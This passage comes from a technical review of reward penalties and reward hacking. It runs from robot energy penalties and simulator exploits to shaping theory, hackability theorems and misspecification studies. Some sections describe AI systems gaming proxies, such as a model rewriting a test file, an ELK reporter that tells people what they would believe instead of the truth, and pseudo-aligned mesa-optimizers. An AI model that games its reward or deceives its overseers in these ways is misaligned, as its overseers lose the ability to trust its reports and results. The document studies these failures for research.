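| Exploit A (12, 9) | 12 | 10.2 | 3 | −15 | −24 |
| Exploit B (11, 3) | 11 | 10.4 | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| Doing nothing (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B scores 1 + λ more than the intended behaviour, so no weight λ makes the intended behaviour the best policy. As λ rises, the best policy changes from A to B at λ = 1/6 and from B to doing nothing at λ = 11/3.

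A complexity penalty can also fail to discourage an exploit that is more complex than the intended behaviour. An exploit with a task reward of 20 and a complexity of 7 scores below the intended behaviour only when λ is above 10/3, and at that weight doing nothing already scores higher than the intended behaviour. A workable weight exists only if the exploit earns less task reward per unit of complexity than the intended behaviour does. The intended behaviour earns 2.5 per unit, so a penalty can discourage A, which earns 1.33, but not B, which earns 3.67, or the exploit with a complexity of 7, which earns 2.86.

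Penalties also change which exploit training finds. At λ = 1, A scores well below the intended behaviour, but a simpler version of A with a reward of 11.8 and a complexity of 5 would score 6.8, compared with 6 for the intended behaviour. The threshold is 1.8 for this version and 0.4 for A, so a designer who set the weight by looking at A would have set it too low.

### Energy and natural gaits

Legged robots provide some of the clearest evidence that unwanted behaviour can cost more than the intended kind. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained controllers for the four-legged Unitree A1 in simulation. The reward at each step was

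r = −20|vₓ − v\*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 τᵀq̇ + 20v\*.

Here v\* is the target speed, vₓ and v_y are the forward and sideways speeds, and ω is the rate of turning. The term τᵀq̇ is the total mechanical power, which is the sum of each motor's torque times the speed of its joint. The last term is a bonus for every step before the robot falls.

This formula does not specify a gait, but the robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, and the same gaits appeared on the real machine. Without the energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet on the ground at high frequency. One simulated robot fell off the terrain after 4 seconds. According to Fu and colleagues, the tapping wastes energy, can burn out the motors and does not transfer to real hardware.

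This may have been an easy case for a penalty. A robot that taps its way forward at the right speed satisfies the rest of the reward as well as one that walks. If the tapping earned no extra task reward, ΔR was zero, and any positive penalty weight would have ruled it out. The evidence for the tapping is a set of foot-contact plots, which do not give its task reward or power use, so the threshold cannot be determined from this experiment.

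The energy term also had the effect of several other penalties. Torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and the size of the actions all fell during training, although none of them was in the reward. But the energy term was not enough without slightly bumpy ground. When the researchers kept the term and trained on flat ground instead, all 10 runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits.

Mechanical power is also only a stand-in for the energy the robot uses. Fu and colleagues estimated it because they could not directly measure energy consumption, which depends on the hardware. A motor that holds a bent leg still draws current, but its joint speed is zero, so the formula gives zero power. The robot could therefore use a lot of energy holding an awkward crouch without being penalised for it.

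The weight of 0.04 was far below the upper limit. At a target of 0.375 metres per second, a robot that stands still loses 7.5 per step for missing the target and gains 7.5 from the bonus, which leaves zero. A robot that walks at exactly the target speed gets 7.5 minus 0.04 times its power, which stays positive up to 187.5 watts. The learned walk used 30.7 units of energy per metre, or about 11 watts if the units are joules. Even so, the robot first learned to stand still and began to move only later in training.

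### Weights that stop the task

Higher penalty weights can make the robot stand still permanently. In *DeepTransition*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2023) trained a simulated quadruped to cross gaps in the ground. The reward favoured forward progress without falling and penalised energy use and peak contact force. They gave each of these three terms a low, medium or high weight and trained a policy for each of the 27 combinations. The low weight was about 1 percent of the high one, and the medium weight was about 50 percent.

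Fourteen of the 27 robots never moved. Eight of those 14 were trained with a low weight on progress and a medium or high weight on at least one penalty, and the other six with a high weight on energy. Another robot walked as far as the first gap and stopped. The most successful policy was trained with a high weight on progress and low weights on both penalties, and it crossed all 2,400 gaps in its test.

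An energy penalty can discourage behaviour that a robot needs to cross a gap, whether or not any exploit exists. In one experiment, the robot changed from a trot to a pronk, a jump with all four feet together, when it reached the gaps. Its energy use relative to its weight and speed rose from 0.84 to 0.93, and the peak forces on its feet also rose. But among four other policies that crossed more than 98 percent of gaps, the change of gait raised energy use in two and lowered it in two.

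In the sweep, the robot with all three weights set low walked to the gap, while the one with all three set high did not move. The ratios between the weights were the same in both cases, so the best policy should also have been the same if the reward had no other terms. The reward also penalised tilting, with a weight that the sweep did not vary, and this may explain the difference. Training may also have failed to find the best policy, as it did when Seyde and colleagues penalised effort on tasks with rare rewards.

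Besides standing still, a controller can avoid penalties by falling, because a fall ends the run. If it expects a negative reward at every step, it does better by falling early. Fu's bonus for staying upright removes much of this incentive. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) addresses it by combining the terms so that the total reward is always positive, and by giving a penalty of 10 if any part of the robot except its knees and feet touches something. In the earlier example, the equivalent is ensuring that a policy can't get a return of zero by quitting when doing the task would give it less.

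### Exploits of the simulator

Most of these controllers train in simulation, where a policy can earn reward by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. The energy term in Fu's reward makes one such exploit possible. When a motor resists the movement of its joint, torque and speed have opposite signs, so the power is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. A simulator that models the contact between foot and ground incorrectly could add spurious energy to a leg's movement, and the policy could earn the bonus by resisting that movement.

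Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, closed this loophole by penalising the absolute value of the motors' total power. If that total is −20 watts, the signed version rewards the robot and the absolute version penalises it. They say they did this to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the contact simulation. Their experiments compare robots with and without vision, not the two versions of the penalty, so they do not show how much the change helped. In the published formula, positive power in one joint can still cancel negative power in another.

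Other papers also give a purpose for their penalties, but their experiments do not isolate the penalties' effect. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain*, point out that simulated motors deliver torque instantly. A policy with rapidly changing commands can therefore succeed in simulation even though a real motor could not keep up. Chang and colleagues penalised torque and changes in action, but they also added noise to the actions, varied the simulated physics and put a separate control layer between the policy and the motors. Any of these measures may have contributed to the robot's top speed of 3.6 metres per second.

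More recent work has the same weakness as evidence. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) includes two penalties "to discourage exploiting simulator physics", but this stated aim is not a measurement of what they prevented. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In earlier training attempts, its four-legged robot hit its joint limits for single time steps, so the designers added a heavily weighted penalty to prevent this. They also penalised contact at the thighs and calves, which stopped the calves from scraping the ground when the robot walked backwards. Still, this is not a controlled test, because designers change many things besides the penalty between attempts.

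Repairing the simulator is an alternative to adding penalties. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) first fits the simulator's physical parameters to the robot. According to the paper, this fit is why the reward needs only four terms: speed tracking and penalties on energy, collisions and the speed at which the feet hit the ground. In terms of the threshold, a penalty increases the reward an exploit loses, while a better simulator removes the extra reward it gains. Repairing the simulator therefore also helps with exploits that incur no extra penalty, which no penalty weight can remove.

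Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings of a robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes several that were accurate on recordings kept back for testing but useless for training policies. Their 10,000 rows of data included no falls, so the networks predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of 512 imagined episodes. Outside the learned simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

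Penalising uncertainty did not solve the problem, even though an exploit of this kind takes the robot into situations that the recordings do not cover. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original paper's policy. With an uncertainty penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. The simulator predicted falls for the second policy by about step 17 of every imagined episode, so the network no longer missed them. An early fall may have scored better because it ended the penalty sooner.

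### Exploits that are simpler than the task

Energy penalties discourage foot-tapping because tapping uses a lot of energy. But many other exploits take less effort than the intended task. A cleaning robot that conceals dirt in one step avoids the work of removing it. In *Countdown-Code*, a model that rewrites the test file does not have to solve the number puzzle. The boat that circled in a lagoon did not need to learn the rest of the course.

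Whether an exploit is more complex than the task can also depend on how complexity is measured. Vamplew's Lego robot kept earning reward by turning left and right alternately on a straight section. Its action changed at every step, so penalising roughness would have reduced its reward more than that of a robot that drove straight ahead, making Δc positive. Penalising program size would have made Δc negative, because a rule that alternates between two turns is shorter than one that reads the sensors and follows a curve.

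A designer who has seen the exploit can choose a complexity measure that penalises it heavily. A general preference for simplicity is chosen without that knowledge, and the behaviour the designer wants may not be the simplest one with a high score. In the Lego robot's case, it probably was not the simplest.

### Simplicity and speed in alignment theory

The AI alignment paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines the same problem more abstractly. It considers a neural network that runs its own search for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it, and calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training selects a mesa-optimizer because it earns a high reward, but its internal objective need not match that reward. It is robustly aligned if the two agree across different situations, and pseudo-aligned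 if they agree only on the training data.

One example is an agent in a maze that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things get identical scores in training. Their behaviour differs only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Because the scores are identical, ΔR is zero, and any difference in the complexity penalty decides which agent has the higher total. If recognising red takes fewer parameters than recognising a door, a penalty on description length (the number of bits needed to write the network down) favours the wrong agent. Hubinger and colleagues point out more generally that a pseudo-aligned objective can have a shorter description than a robustly aligned one.

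"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a penalty on computation time a "double-edged sword". Searching through options takes time, so the penalty discourages networks from becoming mesa-optimizers, which run such a search to meet an objective of their own. But if training produces a mesa-optimizer anyway, a crude objective may be quicker to work with than the intended one, and the penalty then favours the crude objective. These are arguments about what could happen, and the paper has no experiment showing how often it does.

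*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, applies this reasoning to a series of specific penalties. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

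People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translates the information in the predictor will get these cases right, and so will a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers when a thief fools the camera. Since both score perfectly in training, the penalty alone determines which one training selects. ARC therefore looked for a penalty that would always be harder to keep low for the human simulator.

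A penalty on complexity may favour the translator over the human simulator in small systems but not in large ones. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size. The translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, but that dictionary can grow with the predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that the human model takes 1,000 units to write down and the dictionary takes one unit for every ten variables in the predictor. The translator would then be simpler only if the predictor had fewer than 10,000 variables.

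A penalty on computation time has a better chance of discouraging gaming. Simulating a person's reasoning takes work for every question, whereas the translator may reuse work the predictor has already done. This advantage could grow as the predictor grows, but it disappears if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes only a small, fixed amount of computation. ARC left open the possibility that cleverly chosen hard questions would keep the translator faster, and considered the time penalty the most hopeful of those it had examined by then.

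Another proposal penalises the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, while the human simulator seems to need the finished video. ARC's counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that the diamond either is safe or will look safe.

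In other cases the bad reporter can lower the penalty without becoming honest. A translator works only with the predictor whose concepts it translates, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. ARC therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when connected to any other. Memorising this adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under the same few laws would.

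ARC also considered checking whether the reporter's answers on different inputs are consistent with each other. A human simulator that treats each input separately might describe tampering in one situation and miss it in a nearly identical one. But a more elaborate simulator could learn to give answers that look consistent, and it might still need less computation than translating a very large predictor, though ARC describes this argument as far from watertight.

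ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The counterexamples therefore show that a penalty is not guaranteed to select the right reporter, but not how often it would select the wrong one in a real system.

A later prize contest produced more proposals and counterexamples. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a possible world consistent with what a person can observe, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers depend on the predictor's internal state, as an honest translator's would, but carry no information about whether the diamond is there. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this reporter is also simpler and faster than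 the translator.

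## What can be proved about adding terms to a reward

Some results about added reward terms can be proved for any robot and any training algorithm. The oldest concerns terms that guide learning, and the example of a controller that learned to ride a bicycle shows why designers needed it.

### Shaping terms that cancel out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used a version of Sarsa to train an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. When they added a reward for progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Suppose every metre nearer the goal earns 1 and moving away costs nothing. Riding from 100 metres away to 90 metres and back then earns 10, and the agent can repeat this without limit.

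Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that never makes such a loop worthwhile. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Any function of the state can serve as the potential. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, the bicycle gains 10 in added reward on its way to the goal and loses 10 on its way back. Course slides from Brown University (2024) use this intuition to explain the undiscounted case, where the added rewards must sum to zero around every cycle of states.

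The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over three steps, the extra return is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Over N steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is γᴺΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and sₙ is the last state. The second part is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. In a run that never ends, the first part shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy then receives the same extra return, so the added term cannot change which policy is best.

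The cancellation is less obvious with discounting, because circling the goal can still earn a positive reward at every step. At γ = 0.99, a bicycle that circles forever at 100 metres earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 per step from the shaping term, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A bicycle that rides from 100 metres to the goal also collects a discounted total of 100 from it, so the choice between them depends only on the original reward.

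### What must hold when a run ends

Most training runs do end, and then γᴺΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, an agent that starts in a state with a potential of 0 receives 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. It therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

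Removing the shaping reward from the last step does not fix this, because the states just before the end may differ just as much in potential. Grześ shows that the potential of the final state must be zero. This applies to any state in which a run stops, including when it stops because time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in a run that passes through it without stopping.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode cancels the shaping rewards given up to that point. Suppose a legged robot's potential is the distance it has walked, with γ = 1. If it has walked 30 metres when time runs out, it has received 30 in shaping rewards, and the last step subtracts all 30. If the designer omits that subtraction, distance becomes part of the task.

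### Why shaping cannot remove an exploit

A potential-based term adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start, so it preserves the ranking of those policies, including any exploit. In the earlier notation, Δc is zero, so the exploit keeps its advantage at every weight.

In CoastRunners, for example, a designer could choose a potential that rises with the boat's progress around the course. A lap of the lagoon would then earn no extra reward, but it would still earn the points that made circling worthwhile. The potential would also have to be zero at the finish, so a boat that completed the race would then lose the extra reward it had gained on the way.

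Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking that action in that state. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The added term therefore acts as a better first guess, which may speed up training without changing its objective. It could also help training find an exploit sooner.

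Ng and colleagues also show a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant. Such a change does not always do so. In the cleaning-robot example, a movement penalty is not potential-based, since stepping right and back again incurs a total penalty of 2λ, but the best policy stays the same as long as λ is below 4/3.

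The guarantee also doesn't cover penalties on effort and roughness. These penalties are never negative, so they add up to a positive total around any loop of states that takes some effort, while a potential-based term adds up to zero. A penalty meant to stop an exploit that is already the best policy has to fall outside the guarantee, because it must change which policy is best. A penalty that can do this can also make standing still the best policy.

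### Two rewards that can disagree

Keeping the best policy unchanged is only useful if the reward was right to begin with. When it is a proxy, the designer needs to know whether raising it can ever lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Let J be a policy's expected return. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

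J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite order. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the true reward ranks one above the other. A constant proxy is therefore unhackable, although it is useless. The definition covers only policies that the controller can adopt.

In the paper's example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and each reward is a list of values for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

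| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | A disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | the proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen |

The table shows that a small change can make a safe omission unsafe. Leaving out one of the three rooms is safe, but leaving out two is not. Treating the rooms as equal is safe when the kitchen is worth 2 but not when it is worth 3. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the omitted details must together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes.

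Adding the right term can also leave a proxy hackable if its weight is wrong. Suppose the designer starts with the hackable proxy (1, 0, 0) and adds a reward of w for the bedroom. If w is below 1, the proxy still ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. If w is above 1, it ranks the bedroom above the attic and kitchen together. The proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair only if w = 1.

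### The theorem for randomised policies

Even the safe pairs in the table become hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, suppose the true reward is (1, 1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 1, 0). A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

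Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum, in which each state and action contributes its reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits it. In the three-room example, these visit counts are the probabilities of cleaning each room. A robot that cleans the attic 0.1 less often and the kitchen 0.2 more often loses 0.1 on the proxy (1, 1, 0) and gains 0.1 on the true reward. When the visit counts can change slightly in every direction, some change raises one reward and lowers the other unless the two rewards rank all the policies identically.

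The theorem still applies if the controller is limited to policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, or to policies that nearly always pick the same action in a given state, because both sets allow small changes in every direction. This matters for robots because many learned controllers draw their actions at random during training.

A finite list of policies is different because it has gaps between policies. For any true reward and any finite list whose policies do not all have the same visit counts, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. The two policies must tie before their order reverses, and the reward at the first tie is an unhackable proxy.

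This result covers all deterministic policies in a finite environment, but the designer cannot freely choose which differences between policies to ignore. A simplification, as Skalse and colleagues define it, can only turn differences between policies into ties. In their example environment, which has two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies, reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. For one of those 12, a simplification can make the bottom two policies tie, but no useful simplification can make the middle two tie.

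Under the theorem, a composite reward would normally still be hackable if its designer included ten cost terms that matter but omitted an eleventh, or included all eleven with one weight slightly wrong. Adding a potential-based term does not change how the reward ranks policies, so it is safe but cannot fix a bad proxy.

The standard is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of misordered policies makes the rewards hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find either policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change instead, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. They also conclude that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. The claim that these rewards are hackable fits the theorem, but the claim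 about safety goes further, since they also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. To avoid the problem, they suggest restricting the possible policies, limiting how hard training optimises, or using methods such as constrained reinforcement learning.

### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. It describes the world by L attributes that a person values, such as the quality and diversity of the posts on a website. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum. A robot's proxy reward includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that reward as far as it can.

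If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase its score, so the process would not have converged.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes. The true utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited space and attention. The proxy includes only two attributes, advertising revenue and engagement quality. The values below are illustrative, and each attribute has a minimum of zero.

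| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting value. A designer who stopped checking halfway would have thought the proxy was working well.

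Adding diversity to the proxy changes the end point to 5.77 for each of the three included attributes and zero for well-being. True utility is then 17.3, which is higher than at both the start and the previous end point. The new proxy is still hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, which is yes-or-no and so doesn't measure this improvement.

The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. In the main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the loss has no limit if, loosely, changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising an incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. One way to satisfy the condition is for each additional unit of an attribute to add less utility, or take more resources to produce, than the one before.

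These assumptions do not fit every penalty problem. They make every attribute compete for the same resources, so improving one can never improve another as a side effect. But in the walking robots of Fu and colleagues, lower energy use came with less foot slip, though the reward had no term for slip. The theorem also requires the robot to optimise the proxy completely, which real training may not do.

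### Fixed attributes and changing proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that change the process rather than the list of terms. One is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example above, however, there would be no gain, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the remaining resources allow at most 1 each for revenue and engagement, their starting values. The remedy also requires the robot to protect things the designer may not have thought to mention.

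A person could also update the proxy regularly. This does not help if the robot can waste resources, since it might destroy a large amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone steps in. The only guaranteed protection then is to switch it off at once. If the robot lowers omitted attributes only as much as it needs to, the person can do better by choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the gain in utility per unit of resources) for the proxy. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the original proxy was a good choice. By the halfway point all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the person should stop the robot.

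Combining the remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model. At each stage, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes while the others stay fixed. In the example, trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5, and then trading well-being for engagement brings those two to 5 as well. The person must know the sensitivities at every stage, which is a demanding requirement for someone who could not write down a complete reward.

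Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, a safe reward would need an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. A random or simple policy is safe because it is not competent enough to do much harm, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives useful results. Their theorem covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, so it does not apply to a penalty on the actions themselves.

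### Is gaming inevitable when evaluation is finite?

A recent economic version of the argument claims much more. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Let w be a quality's value to the designer and r its weight in the evaluation. The agent acts as if the quality were worth

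θr + (1 − θ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − θ)w if not.

Here θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own aims, drives the agent. Each extra unit of effort on a quality brings a smaller improvement than the last.

The central result is that the agent puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the designer would choose, because it undervalues them relative to the others. For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable and each improves with the square root of effort. If the evaluation covers only one, with r = w = 1 and θ = 0.5, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into that one. The designer would prefer an even split, which would avoid a loss of about 5 percent of the achievable value.

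Wang and Huang call this a proof that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but it covers only neglect. The agent in their model can raise its score on a quality only by improving that quality, so the model excludes exploits like circling in a lagoon or rewriting a test file. They also assume a particular form for the agent's objective, and list this assumption separately from the five axioms.

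They also claim that gaming grows without bound as agents get more tools, because each interacting pair of tools adds a quality to check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation that checks five qualities per tool would then cover 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. The fall in coverage does follow if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs.

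Wang and Huang's first result shows that some distortion exists, but not that it increases as coverage falls, as they say it does. Low coverage alone is not enough to predict the loss. In the square-root example, covering one quality out of 10 loses 3.5 percent of the achievable value, while covering one out of 100 loses only 0.5 percent, because the agent still divides its effort correctly among the uncovered qualities, which are now almost all of them. The loss can be severe when the designer's aims have little influence. At θ = 0.99, covering one quality out of 100 loses about 80 percent.

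There is a similar gap in the paper's prediction that an agent will put too much effort into a covered quality whenever r is greater than w. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, with θ = 0.5 and the same square-root returns. The evaluation gives the first a weight of 1.4 and the second a weight of 5, and leaves out the third. The first quality gets 13 percent of the effort instead of a third, because the second draws effort away from it. A designer therefore can't judge a reward term by its own weight alone.

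The paper also argues that a single overall score covers only one quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But the designer's true objective in the model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a score equal to that sum would omit nothing. The difficulty is making the score accurate, and the number of outputs does not determine whether it is.

Wang and Huang also claim, but only as a conjecture, that a sufficiently capable agent will start to degrade the evaluation itself. They propose testing their claim about tools directly by giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores, but they report no results.

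## How large a penalty should be

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that almost any error in a penalty's weight leaves a reward hackable, but it does not predict how much harm a given error will do. The exploit still increases the total reward if the penalty is too small, and a penalty that is too large can make a robot stop attempting the task.

### Penalties that are too small

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) measured the harm from flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID task, it tightens or loosens distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane, and in the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

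Each of the nine proxy rewards for these tasks has a deliberate flaw of one of three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity meant to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

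For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored every network on the true reward.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
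| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses speed instead of commuting time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| COVID | penalises harm to health too little | misweighting | no | no |
| COVID | ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | penalises jerky movement too little | misweighting | no | no |
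| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Glucose | uses health risk instead of cost | ontological | yes | no |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly at a particular network size, where the controller switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions and warn that a designer who extrapolates from smaller networks will not predict them.

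Only one of the four misweighted proxies, the one with too small a penalty on lane changes, did worse as networks grew. But a wrong weight that causes no problem in larger networks can still cause one with longer training. In the same study, Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid controller for longer and longer on a reward that penalised jerky movement too little. The proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward fell as the proxy kept rising.

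The study's data also suggest that misweighting may cause more trouble than the table shows. Pan and colleagues built a set of policies to test methods of detecting bad behaviour, and one of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. The set includes a misweighted proxy on each of two road networks. On one network 7 of the 10 policies were problematic, and on the other 9 of the 12 were, but the table counts only one misweighted traffic proxy as harmful.

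The clearest phase transition came from an ontological error. When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Large networks stopped the merging cars instead. Suppose 20 cars share the road and one of them needs to merge. If it merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second and the average speed is 19. Stopping the car raises the proxy by 1 metre per second, but the car never reaches its destination.

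In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but it would have been unpopular, which the proxy did not measure. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. The study priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so the extra insulin would save money only if it prevented at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. It prevented fewer, so a patient who could not afford the insulin would have preferred the smaller network's treatment.

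An extra penalty did no harm in one case. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane in the game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane.

Checking whether the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together is not a reliable way to spot a bad weight, because in most of these tasks they did so even for fully trained controllers that had gamed the proxy. Comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one was also unreliable. One detector that did this gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 89 percent of the time on a misweighted traffic task, but only 45 percent of the time on the COVID task, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

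### Crash rates that a reward accepts

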